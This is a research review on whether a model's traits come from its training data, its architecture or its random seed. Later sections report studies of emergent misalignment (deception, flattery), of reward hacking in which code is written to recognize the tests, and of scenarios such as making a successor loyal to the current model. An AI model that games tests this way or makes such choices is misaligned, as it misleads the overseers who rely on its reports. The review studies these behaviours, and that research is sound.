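Someone who counts the training objective as data can explain away the task's large effect on vision models. This argument doesn't work when researchers change something that carries no information about the world, such as a network's random initial weights.

### Changing only the seed

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, showing each copy the same photos in the same order and varying only the initial weights. All ten had similar accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9%. The researchers then ran 1,000 test photos through each copy and measured the distance between every two photos at every layer. For each pair of copies, they correlated the two lists of distances and squared the correlation to get the share of the variation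 in one list that the other accounts for.

The copies agreed closely in the first layer and less in each later one, down to 44% in the last (a correlation of about 0.66). For a second network design, agreement in the last layer was 71%. Agreement between copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, fell to 62% in one late layer but rose back to 84% just before the output.

The copies differed mostly in how they represented individual photos. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the photos in each category and compared only the distances between the ten averages, the copies shared 88% of the variation. Two copies might both place cats near dogs but differ in which cats they place closest together. This makes sense, because training a classifier rewards separating the categories, not any particular arrangement inside them. Changing the seed had about as large an effect as training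 on completely different photos from the same categories.

The copies also grew less alike as they trained, with agreement high after the first pass through the data and falling as accuracy rose. Huh and colleagues saw the opposite trend, but they compared finished models of different quality, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a better score doesn't automatically make two networks more alike.

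Differences like these could be harmless. Bansal and colleagues stitched together image classifiers trained from different seeds and lost only about three points of accuracy. The effect on behavior is clearer in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small output classifier and the order of the examples.

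On ordinary test sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label 93.1% of the time. McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to catch shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that predicts an implication whenever the second sentence reuses the first one's words will get this wrong. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the copies scored from 0% to 66%.

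Training might produce a model that uses either the shortcut or the real rule, because the two can have nearly the same training accuracy. Suppose 1,000 training pairs reuse words in this way, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on 10 of them. A copy that relies on the shortcut loses one percentage point of accuracy on those pairs and much less on the whole training set, but it scores zero on a test made up only of exceptions.

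More training probably wouldn't bring the copies together. Juneja and others (2022), as summarized in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that copies that handle such sentences fairly well and copies that fail lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of possible weights where the loss stays low. Training moves the weights in small steps that mostly lower the loss, so they tend to stay in the basin they have reached.

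### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new examples of the kind it trained on. To look for underspecification, the Google team trained copies of a model with different seeds, confirmed that they scored alike on the ordinary test, and then gave them an unusual test. In the table, ± marks one standard deviation between copies.

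| Copies | What varied | Ordinary test | Unusual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 BERT-base (McCoy and colleagues) | Classifier's initial weights, order of examples | 83.6–84.8% | 0–66% on swapped sentences |
| 50 ResNet-50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | Seed | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 19.7% ± 2.4 on heavily pixelated photos |
| 30 large ResNets pretrained on 300 million photos (D'Amour and colleagues) | Fine-tuning seed and type of initial weights | 86.2% ± 0.1 | 46.2% ± 1.9 on photos with altered contrast |
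| 100 BERT-large (D'Amour and colleagues) | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 96.0–96.5% at resolving pronouns | 0.26–0.51 reliance on gender |

The last row concerns gender bias. D'Amour and colleagues gave the models sentences with a profession and a gendered pronoun, and measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the answer. They then correlated this effect with the percentage of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across copies, while an earlier study of very different kinds of models had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies. Accuracy was a poor predictor of which copies were more biased.

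The ResNet-50s varied less on some tests, by only 0.3 points on brightened photos and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Some unusual tests evidently depend on the same abilities as the ordinary one, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones do. Ten copies of a model that reads retina scans behaved alike on the four camera types used in training, but two of them gave clearly different risk estimates on a fifth.

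If large networks converge because they can all reach the best solution, bigger models should depend less on the random seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a counterexample. The study fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80% for the smaller model and 2.24% for the larger. Part of this spread comes from using a limited set of test questions. The study estimates that with an unlimited test set, the standard deviations would be 0.21% and 2.08%, so the larger model's runs differed about ten times as much. Fine-tuning BERT is known to go badly in some runs, so this may be a failure of the training procedure more than a choice between equally good solutions.

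The best figures for pretraining come from language models with 1.3 billion weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the initial weights, the order of the data, or both can move these models' benchmark accuracy by 2–4%. These differences are modest compared with McCoy's, but they are as large as many published gains from new architectures.

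This makes small comparisons of architectures hard to interpret. Olmo Hybrid scored 2.5 points below its transformer counterpart on coding, which is within Allen-Zhu's range. The Olmo models are about five times larger than Allen-Zhu's and were trained on 60 times as much text, which may well shrink the noise, but with one run of each design, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the architecture. Noise of this size can also hide a real difference between two architectures that seem to perform alike.

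### Changing the architecture

Architecture matters most on tasks with exact rules. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing a small part of a transformer. Each neuron passes its input through a fixed curve, usually GeLU. They let the shape of the curve adapt to one dataset, using examples held back from ordinary training, and in some versions did the same for a function inside attention. They then froze the shapes and trained new models from random weights, on the same dataset or a different one.

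On small algorithmic tasks, models with the new curves learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. On some tasks, ordinary transformers fitted the training data perfectly but still made mistakes on new examples, and the new curves fixed this. On others, the ordinary transformer's success depended heavily on the seed, while nearly every run with the new curves succeeded. A better-suited architecture can therefore make the outcome of training on the same data depend less on the seed.

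Few of these architectures' gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the architectures did worse than a plain transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for. On stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia and computer code, however, all the designs performed about the same, and curves tuned for one dataset worked about as well on the others. On a set of children's stories, the best curves usually raised next-token prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point.

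A defender of Betker's claim could fairly reply that the models were tiny, and Teney and colleagues concede that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data. They also compared designs across tasks after a fixed number of steps, so some of the weaker ones might have caught up. But more steps can't fix a model that already fits its training data perfectly and still gets new examples wrong. The small differences on text don't show that architecture is irrelevant there, since the search covered only a narrow family of transformers.

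Allen-Zhu compared more distant designs on synthetic tasks. In one, the model reads a scrambled list of links, each pairing an item with the one that follows it, and must name the item several links after a given one without writing down the intermediate steps. On the same data, transformers managed 8 links in one version of the task and 16 in another, while recurrent designs such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet managed 4 in both. But the recurrent models stored about 40% more facts from made-up biographies. Allen-Zhu had first given every design the same small layers for mixing neighboring tokens, because only some already had a convolution that does this. Without its convolution, Mamba-2 did only about as well as a much simpler design.

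These differences are hard to see in ordinary pretraining at a small scale. At 1.3 billion weights, every model failed even two-step reasoning, so none could show an advantage in reasoning depth. Allen-Zhu reports early results from models with 1 to 8 billion weights, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, in which some patterns from the synthetic tasks became clear, including a strong advantage for transformers with the added mixing layers. Larger scale can therefore reveal differences between architectures as well as erase them.

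Differences in how models group concepts are harder to attribute to architecture. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 40 models group words the way people do, for example by putting robins with birds and chairs with furniture. They clustered each model's vectors for 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments and scored how well the clusters matched the 34 human categories, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models 100 times its size. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage in both directions, while the larger models were mostly decoders, which read from left to right.

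To rule out the training data as the cause, Shani and colleagues repeated the comparison with four model families they considered matched in data: GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5. Encoders still did better. This is a weak control because T5 is the only one of the four with an encoder. The objectives also differ. Decoders learn to predict the next token, whereas BERT and T5 learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Shani and colleagues suspect that the objective explains why encoders better reflect which members of a category people find typical. The result is a fair counterexample to the "nothing else" claim, but it doesn't show that the architecture is responsible.

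### The same output from different insides

In most of these cases the models eventually behave differently on some input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where they behave the same on every input. Each network draws a single image, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its color as output. Running a network on every pixel shows everything it can do, and a language model can't be checked this completely.

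One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking favorites from a set of 15 and letting the site mutate them. After many generations, someone arrived at an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted that network into a standard layered form, then trained a second network of the same form, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by SGD. The two networks' images are effectively identical.

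The networks had little in common internally. The Picbreeder network encoded the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and reused the same calculation for both sides. The SGD network had no symmetric pattern until its output layer and drew the two halves separately. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while the same kind of change in the SGD network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's kind of organization a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one idea into pieces and tangles them with unrelated ones.

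A rotation doesn't explain the difference, which remained when the researchers looked along other directions in the activations and changed many weights at once.

It is less clear that the two networks had the same training data. The SGD network learned only from the finished skull. The Picbreeder network descended from networks that had drawn other pictures, each of which a person had chosen, so its history contains information that the skull alone does not. If that history counts as data, the example supports the case for data, although it also shows that a full record of a model's behavior is not enough to reproduce its internal structure. This is a toy example, but Kumar and colleagues argue that large models may have the same flaw. They cite GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. That is suggestive, but no one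 has compared a large language model with one that behaves the same way and is well organized inside.

### The same numbers and a different starting point

The weights that fine-tuning starts from can determine what a model learns from new data. Cloud and others (2025) reported an odd case of this, which they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favorite animal more often than before. The preference transferred when the teacher and student started from the same weights, but generally didn't when they started from different ones.

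*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested the failure directly by having Qwen and OLMo models teach each other to prefer cats, dogs or tigers. In four of the six cases, the student named the animal less often than before training. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) found something similar for coding skill. A student recovered much of its teacher's 7.9-point advantage on a coding test when the two models had a common ancestor. Two teachers with far larger advantages, 17.7 and 40.3 points, passed on none of them to students with which they shared no ancestor.

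Qwen and OLMo were also pretrained on different text, so their different starting weights are partly an effect of data. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by starting a teacher and a student, both small networks, from the same random weights. The teacher learns to read handwritten digits, while the student receives only random noise and three teacher outputs unrelated to digits. The paper attributes the transfer to the shared starting weights, which give the two networks a common coordinate system, so a change in one means the same thing in the other.

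Even with a shared starting point, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared if the opening instructions to the student differed between training and testing, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1. A shared starting point therefore looks necessary but not sufficient. These failures matter for the claim that the dataset determines the model, because identical lists of numbers changed one model's favorite animal but not another's.

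### Where the data leave a choice

The numbers contain no information about animals, and a photo classifier's objective doesn't specify how to arrange photos within a category. Models agree well where the training data determine the answer and much less where they don't. This is also why the Parc models could match closely on ordinary web text, while McCoy's copies of BERT, which share even their pretraining, differed on rare sentences.

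D'Amour and colleagues found both situations in one benchmark. StereoSet gives a language model a gap in a text and three ways to fill it: a nonsensical one, a sensible one that fits a social stereotype, and a sensible one that goes against it. Telling sense from nonsense is close to what a language model trains for, but choosing between the two sensible options isn't, because either could occur. They pretrained BERT-large five times on the same Wikipedia articles and books, changing only the seed. The five models differed more in how often they chose the stereotype than in how well they spotted nonsense.

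Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the scores of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. This comparison somewhat overstates the seed's effect, because the top entries on a leaderboard tend to have similar scores. BERT-large is also tiny by current standards, and the seed might matter less for a larger model trained on far more text. Still, a difference in bias between two models, each trained once, can't safely be attributed to their data.

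Many of the traits people care about in a language model are probably of this second kind. Web text contains prejudiced and unprejudiced sentences, polite and rude replies, and people who comply with requests and people who refuse. Models can predict all of that text well and still differ somewhat in what they do by default. Nielsen and colleagues' proof about nearly equal predictions also supports this.

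Models can differ where their training data doesn't fully constrain them, but they don't always. McCoy's copies were fairly consistent on five of the six groups of trick sentences, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues' diffusion models generated nearly the same new faces after training on separate sets of photos. In such cases, the networks' shared biases probably lead them to similar solutions.

The remaining disagreement is about the remedy. McCoy and colleagues suggest that models may need stronger inductive biases, which would mean changing the architecture or the training method. Someone who agrees with Betker would instead add the missing cases to the training set. With enough sentences about doctors visiting lawyers, the shortcut would stop working. Both remedies could work, but adding cases requires knowing which ones are missing, and the dataset would determine only the behavior its examples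 cover.

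## Does changing the data mixture change a model's traits?

When different architectures converge on shared data, that is evidence that architecture matters little, but it doesn't show how much data matters. The models might have turned out the same on any other text, as the Pythia and Parc models did early in training. To measure the effect of data, researchers have to change the data and hold the rest of the training setup fixed.

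### One recipe, many datasets

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing training datasets. It provides 240 trillion tokens of web text and fixes one transformer and one set of training settings for each of five scales, with models of 400 million to 7 billion weights. Participants choose which text to keep, train the prescribed model on it and run 53 tests on the result. Any difference between two entries comes from the data or the random seed.

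The choice of training data made a large difference to MMLU scores. After 280 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline, which the researchers built themselves, scored 50.8%. The same model trained on FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered web collection, scored 37.3%. Random guessing would score 25%. With half as many tokens, the DCLM-Baseline model still scored 38.3%, slightly above the FineWeb-Edu model trained on all 280 billion.

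The team made DCLM-Baseline by keeping the 10% of web pages that a simple classifier rated most like instructions with their answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. A filter like this may favor text that resembles exam questions, which would exaggerate the gap on MMLU. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gap, since the score didn't fall when the team removed passages that overlapped with the exam. DCLM-Baseline also led on the average of all 53 tests, by 31.8 to 24.5, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

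### Data next to architecture at equal compute

Olmo Hybrid is the best available point of comparison because it used about as much computation per token as the transformer it was modeled on. It matched that transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens, and DCLM-Baseline beat FineWeb-Edu's score with 50% fewer. One good change of architecture and one good change of data therefore each roughly halved the computation needed for training. The comparison is loose because the Olmo models trained on about 20 times as many tokens and started from a dataset that was already good.

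In another comparison, from the Olmo project, Merrill and colleagues gave both models a short second stage of training after pretraining, called mid-training, on a different data mixture. Each mid-training run used 100 billion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for pretraining.

| Test | Transformer, before and after mid-training | Hybrid, before and after mid-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math | 23.3 → 59.8 | 27.0 → 61.2 |
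| Coding | 19.6 → 32.1 | 17.1 → 32.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 → 36.6 | 35.7 → 43.1 |

On math, each model gained more than 34 points after mid-training on the new mixture, while the architectures never differed by more than 4 points. After pretraining, the hybrid had been worse at coding, and its architecture seemed to be the reason, but that gap disappeared. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, mixture and architecture had effects of about the same size. Mid-training also adds tokens and changes some settings, so the mixture doesn't account for all of the gain, but training on 2% more of the old text is unlikely to have doubled a math score.

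*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by the Alice AI team at the Russian company Yandex, measures both effects in one series of runs. The team trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The first combined an older Yandex data mixture with an existing hybrid architecture, and each later model added one change to the previous model's setup.

| Tests | Starting score | New data | New architecture | New training settings |
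| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual knowledge, in Russian | 55.3 | +4.8 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Math | 68.8 | +3.9 | −0.7 | +3.3 |
| Programming | 74.7 | +4.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| MMLU Pro, in English and Russian | 53.4 | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.0 |
| Average | 63.0 | +3.9 | +1.7 | +0.5 |

The new data helped on all 13 tests, and its average gain was more than twice that of the new architecture. MMLU Pro was again the exception. With one run per configuration, the smaller differences could be noise from the random seed. The changes also came in a fixed order, so we can't tell whether the new architecture would have helped more with the old data. The four models trained on the same number of tokens, which isn't quite the same amount of compute.

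All these numbers also depend on which changes the developers chose to try. Yandex replaced one curated data mixture with a better one, and one modern hybrid architecture with another. Training on unfiltered web pages, or using an LSTM, would presumably have given much worse results. Among reasonable options, the data usually made a bigger difference than the architecture, but the architecture still mattered.

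### Changing only the proportions

DataComp-LM mostly changes which web pages are included. A narrower test, closer to the usual meaning of "data mixture", keeps the same sources and changes their proportions. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) does this with a fixed total of 30 billion tokens. As the ratio of general-knowledge text to math text went from 7:1 to 3:1 to 1:1, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 28.6% to 40.0% to 54.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 31.5% and 31.8%. These models were barely above guessing on MMLU, so a larger model might have lost more general knowledge from the same change.

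The same runs also allow a comparison between changing the data and changing the objective. The paper's own method keeps the mixture fixed and changes how much weight each kind of text gets in the training loss. This raised GSM8K scores by 5 to 7 points, while changing the mixture ratio from 7:1 to 1:1 raised them by 26.

Developers deliberately adjust the data mixture to change what a model is good at. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training about 60 small models for each experiment, each on a different mixture, and fitting a function that predicts coding, math and knowledge scores from the proportions. The developers then use that function to search for the best mixture.

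A data mixture that works for a small model may not work for a large one, though. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, trace much of the problem to repetition. If a source has n tokens and makes up a share h of a run of T tokens, the model reads it T·h/n times. Their copy of WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles, has 117 million tokens. At a 10% share, a run of 10 billion tokens repeats it about 8.6 times, while a trial run one sixteenth as long doesn't get through it once. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, the best share of ordinary web text estimated from trials of that length was off by 85 percentage points. When the researchers also shrank the sources to match the number of repetitions, the error was 10 points.

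Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked much the same across model sizes, which doesn't necessarily contradict this. They enlarged the pool of text in step with the training budget, so scarce sources didn't repeat more often in the larger runs. The effect of a data mixture therefore depends on the size of each source and the length of the run, as well as the proportions.

### Removing knowledge before training

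Skills respond to data gradually. Knowledge of a narrow subject is a cleaner test, because developers can try to leave it out altogether. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the dangerous knowledge indirectly, using harmless questions as a proxy. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight transformers on 550 billion tokens each, with the same architecture and settings. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

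A flaw in the question set would have hidden much of the effect. Each question has four options, but always picking the longest one gave the right answer 46% of the time. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a separate version that never showed the model the options side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on that version. They showed no apparent net loss in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

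O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still knew little about the removed topics. This is a harsher test than ordinary post-training, which they didn't test directly because they gave the models no chat training. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of this kind of fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics, but it left the filtered models unchanged.

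The filter removed facts but not the ability to use them, since the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The researchers also added false biology to the training text, expecting this to strengthen the filter's effect, but it mostly didn't help.

### Pretraining text about AI

Dispositions are harder to filter out of training data than facts, because no list of keywords covers them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether models pick up tendencies from what their training text says about AI systems. They used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as the baseline and trained three others of the same size and design. For the first, they removed about 9% of documents to exclude most text about AI. For the second, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behave badly in high-stakes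 situations. For the third, they added a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems behave well.

The test has 4,174 questions, each presenting a scenario with an aligned and a misaligned option. For example, a model might choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or to the current model. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. The researchers left the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to situations they didn't cover.

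| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than deleting bad ones, and the improvement carried over to the held-back questions. Adding bad examples had little effect, possibly because ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous machines. The 9% result probably makes the method look better than it is, since the model had read about 2,800 documents for every article question. The 6% result is better evidence, although all the scenarios came from writing about AI safety and the same language model wrote every question.

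Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Post-training narrowed this difference but didn't remove it. The model that had read about misbehaving AI went from worse than the unfiltered model to better. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it.

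Timing made only a small difference. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining gave 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, against 13.2% for adding them throughout. Adding the examples lowered average benchmark performance by 2 to 4 points. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so there is only one per condition. Multiple-choice answers from a fairly small model are also weak evidence of what a capable model would do with real tools.

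### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Developers usually start from a finished pretrained model, so they also need to know how much they can change its traits afterward. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied this with 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment known from human psychology. To measure anchoring, for example, they ask a model what share of a budget to allocate, then ask again after mentioning 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

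Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two collections of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each of the four combinations. OLMo's developers had originally fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, and T5's developers had used Flan. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar biases, and if they come from pretraining, models that started from the same pretrained model should.

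The retrained models clustered more by pretrained model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which is near 1 if groups are tight and well separated and near 0 if they overlap, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. On two biases where the original OLMo and T5 assistants leaned in opposite directions, most of the retrained models kept the direction of their pretrained model, whichever instruction data they were trained on.

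That 0.104 still indicates only weak grouping. Across all 32 scores, models with different parents were only about 12% further apart than models with the same parent. For instruction data, the difference was 4%. The seed also contributed, and bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than exam scores did. Pretraining therefore had more influence than instruction data, but both effects were modest and much of the variation came from other sources.

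The experiment also doesn't isolate pretraining data, because T5 differs from OLMo in architecture (it has an encoder), objective and size. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that others had fine-tuned. Llama 2 and Mistral are much closer in design, which makes their pretraining data a more likely cause, but their developers haven't published that data.

### One fine-tuning set, eight different models

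Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect when the examples are harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on the same 13 datasets with one procedure, then tested them for eight behaviors, including deception and flattery, on questions outside the subject of the training examples.

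If r is how often a model misbehaved before fine-tuning and r′ how often it did so afterward, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so Δ is 0.5. The averages over all behaviors and datasets were:

| Model | Average shift |
| --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
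| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The two extreme results, from Ministral and Qwen3.8, are both doubtful. Ministral lost almost 7 points on ordinary capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability rather than changed traits. Qwen3.8 is a hybrid with attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and LoRA fine-tuning left the recurrent pathway in the other 48 untouched, so the method may have had little effect on this architecture. The six models in between still differ almost fourfold, with no clear relation to size. Each model was fine-tuned only once on each dataset, so it is unknown how much these results would change with a new seed.

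An average also hides what kind of misbehavior a model picked up. Gemma-4-31B barely moved overall, but its shift on deception was 0.425, larger than Qwen3-8B's. The same examples gave these models different kinds of misbehavior as well as different amounts. Because the models differ in pretraining data, architecture and earlier post-training, this design can't show which of these made one model more susceptible than another.

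In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They used a model's activations on a question before harmful fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmful its answers would be afterward. The rest depended partly on the fine-tuning examples, as the same model gave harmful answers to different questions after training on different datasets.

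There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that speed disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length.

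Later training can also hide a trait without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes misaligned versions of OpenAI models that received further training on helpful, harmless conversations. With more of this training, they did better on standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt set them up as a coding assistant, which resembled the original bad data.

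### When the reward supplies the examples

In all of these experiments the training text existed before the run, so in principle someone could search it for the trait. Reinforcement learning is different. Developers supply prompts and a reward function, and the model writes the responses it learns from. In the simplest version, a response y to a prompt x changes the weights by

Δθ = η · (R − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

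where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that response, ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, R is the reward, b is a typical reward for comparison, and η sets the step size. Responses that beat the typical reward become more likely and the others less likely. With R − b set to 1 and y taken from a corpus, the formula describes ordinary next-token training. So a well-rewarded response does the work of a training example, but nobody collected it.

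Suppose a model is trained to write programs that pass a set of tests, and on 1% of attempts it cheats by writing code that recognizes the tests. Cheating always earns the reward, while honest attempts earn it 20% of the time. If the developer repeatedly retrains the model to imitate its own rewarded attempts, and honest attempts get no better, the odds of cheating multiply by five each round. The cheating rate climbs from 1% to about 5%, 20%, 56% and 86%. If the tests caught the cheating, retraining the same model on the same prompts would push the rate toward zero. The developer would not have given the model a document recommending cheating or honesty in either case.

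MacDiarmid and others (2025) documented a case in realistic reinforcement learning where reward hacking, or getting high scores for work that misses the point of the task, led a model to misbehave in other ways that the reward had never scored. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard alignment training afterward made the model behave safely in chat, but it stayed misaligned on tasks where it had to act as an agent.

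The summary also reports that the broader misalignment went away when the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behavior. So the reward's effect depended on what earlier text had taught the model to associate with cheating. This is purely an effect of data only if the model's own responses count as data. Otherwise, the data mixture was only part of the cause, and the corpus alone wouldn't have been enough to predict the result.

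### Which traits follow which part of training

Knowledge and skills are the traits that follow pretraining data most closely. Training on different text with the same recipe changed them by large amounts, and the one kind of knowledge that researchers deliberately left out was hard to add back. The link to pretraining holds only if pretraining includes mid-training, which improved the Olmo models' math more than the 6 trillion tokens before it did.

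The evidence on dispositions is more mixed. Pretraining text partly determines how a model answers dilemmas about AI, and this effect survived moderate post-training. Cognitive biases depend on the pretrained model, though the evidence that its data causes them is weaker. Emergent misalignment depends mostly on post-training. Domingues and colleagues trained some models on prompts with harmful answers and others on the same prompts with harmless answers. The models given harmless answers hardly shifted, so the harmful answers caused the change, though the starting model affected its size. A habit learned from reward depends on the reward function and on what the model already associated with the habit.

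Some traits follow neither stage's data. For example, architecture better predicts how well a model retrieves information from long documents. After the same procedure for extending their context, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on a test with 64,000-token inputs and its transformer counterpart scored 70.9, although they had trained on nearly the same text. Other traits depend on the random seed, such as how strongly a copy of BERT favors stereotypes.

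## Is the data mixture what models inherit?

Training on different text can change a model's skills by tens of points, so data clearly matters. Claim C is the stronger claim that the data mixture is what one model passes on to the next and also accounts for most of the differences between models. Geneticists measure both with a single number, heritability, and the old disputes about how to interpret it also apply to models.

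### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and one range of environments, that comes from differences in what the members inherited:

H² = V_G / V_P

V_P is the variance of the trait, the average squared distance from the population's mean, and V_G is the part of that variance due to genetic differences. If heights in a group have a variance of 50 and genetic differences account for 40 of it, the heritability of height in that group is 0.8.

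The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* also gives a version of heritability that breeders use. They select parents that exceed the population's average by some amount S, measure the amount R by which the offspring exceed that average, and divide R by S. Suppose developers build successors only from models that refuse requests 20 percentage points more often than average, and the successors refuse 15 percentage points more often than that same average. The heritability of refusal in this population is then 15/20, or 0.75.

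A thought experiment from the same entry gives another way to think about heritability. Suppose one student is 6'2" and another is 4'2", and we clone both and raise each clone in the other student's environment. If the clones grow to the same heights as their originals, genes explain the difference, and if the heights swap, the environment does. Nobody can do this with people, but a model can be copied in minutes. The experiment in which Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between two pretrained models has this design. The pretrained weights correspond to the genes, and the instruction data corresponds to the environment. The retrained models' cognitive biases depended more on the pretrained weights than on the instruction data, although both effects were weak.

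A data mixture is harder to classify. It is part of the inheritance if the next developer reuses it, but part of the environment if the developer assembles a new one. An experiment can therefore show that data has a large effect without showing that models inherit the data.

Heritability also depends on the population being measured. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT all had the same recipe, but their scores on one kind of trick sentence ranged from 0% to 66%. Nothing inherited differed between the copies, so the heritability of that score among them is zero. It could be much higher among models with different recipes.

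### A share of variance is not a share of causation

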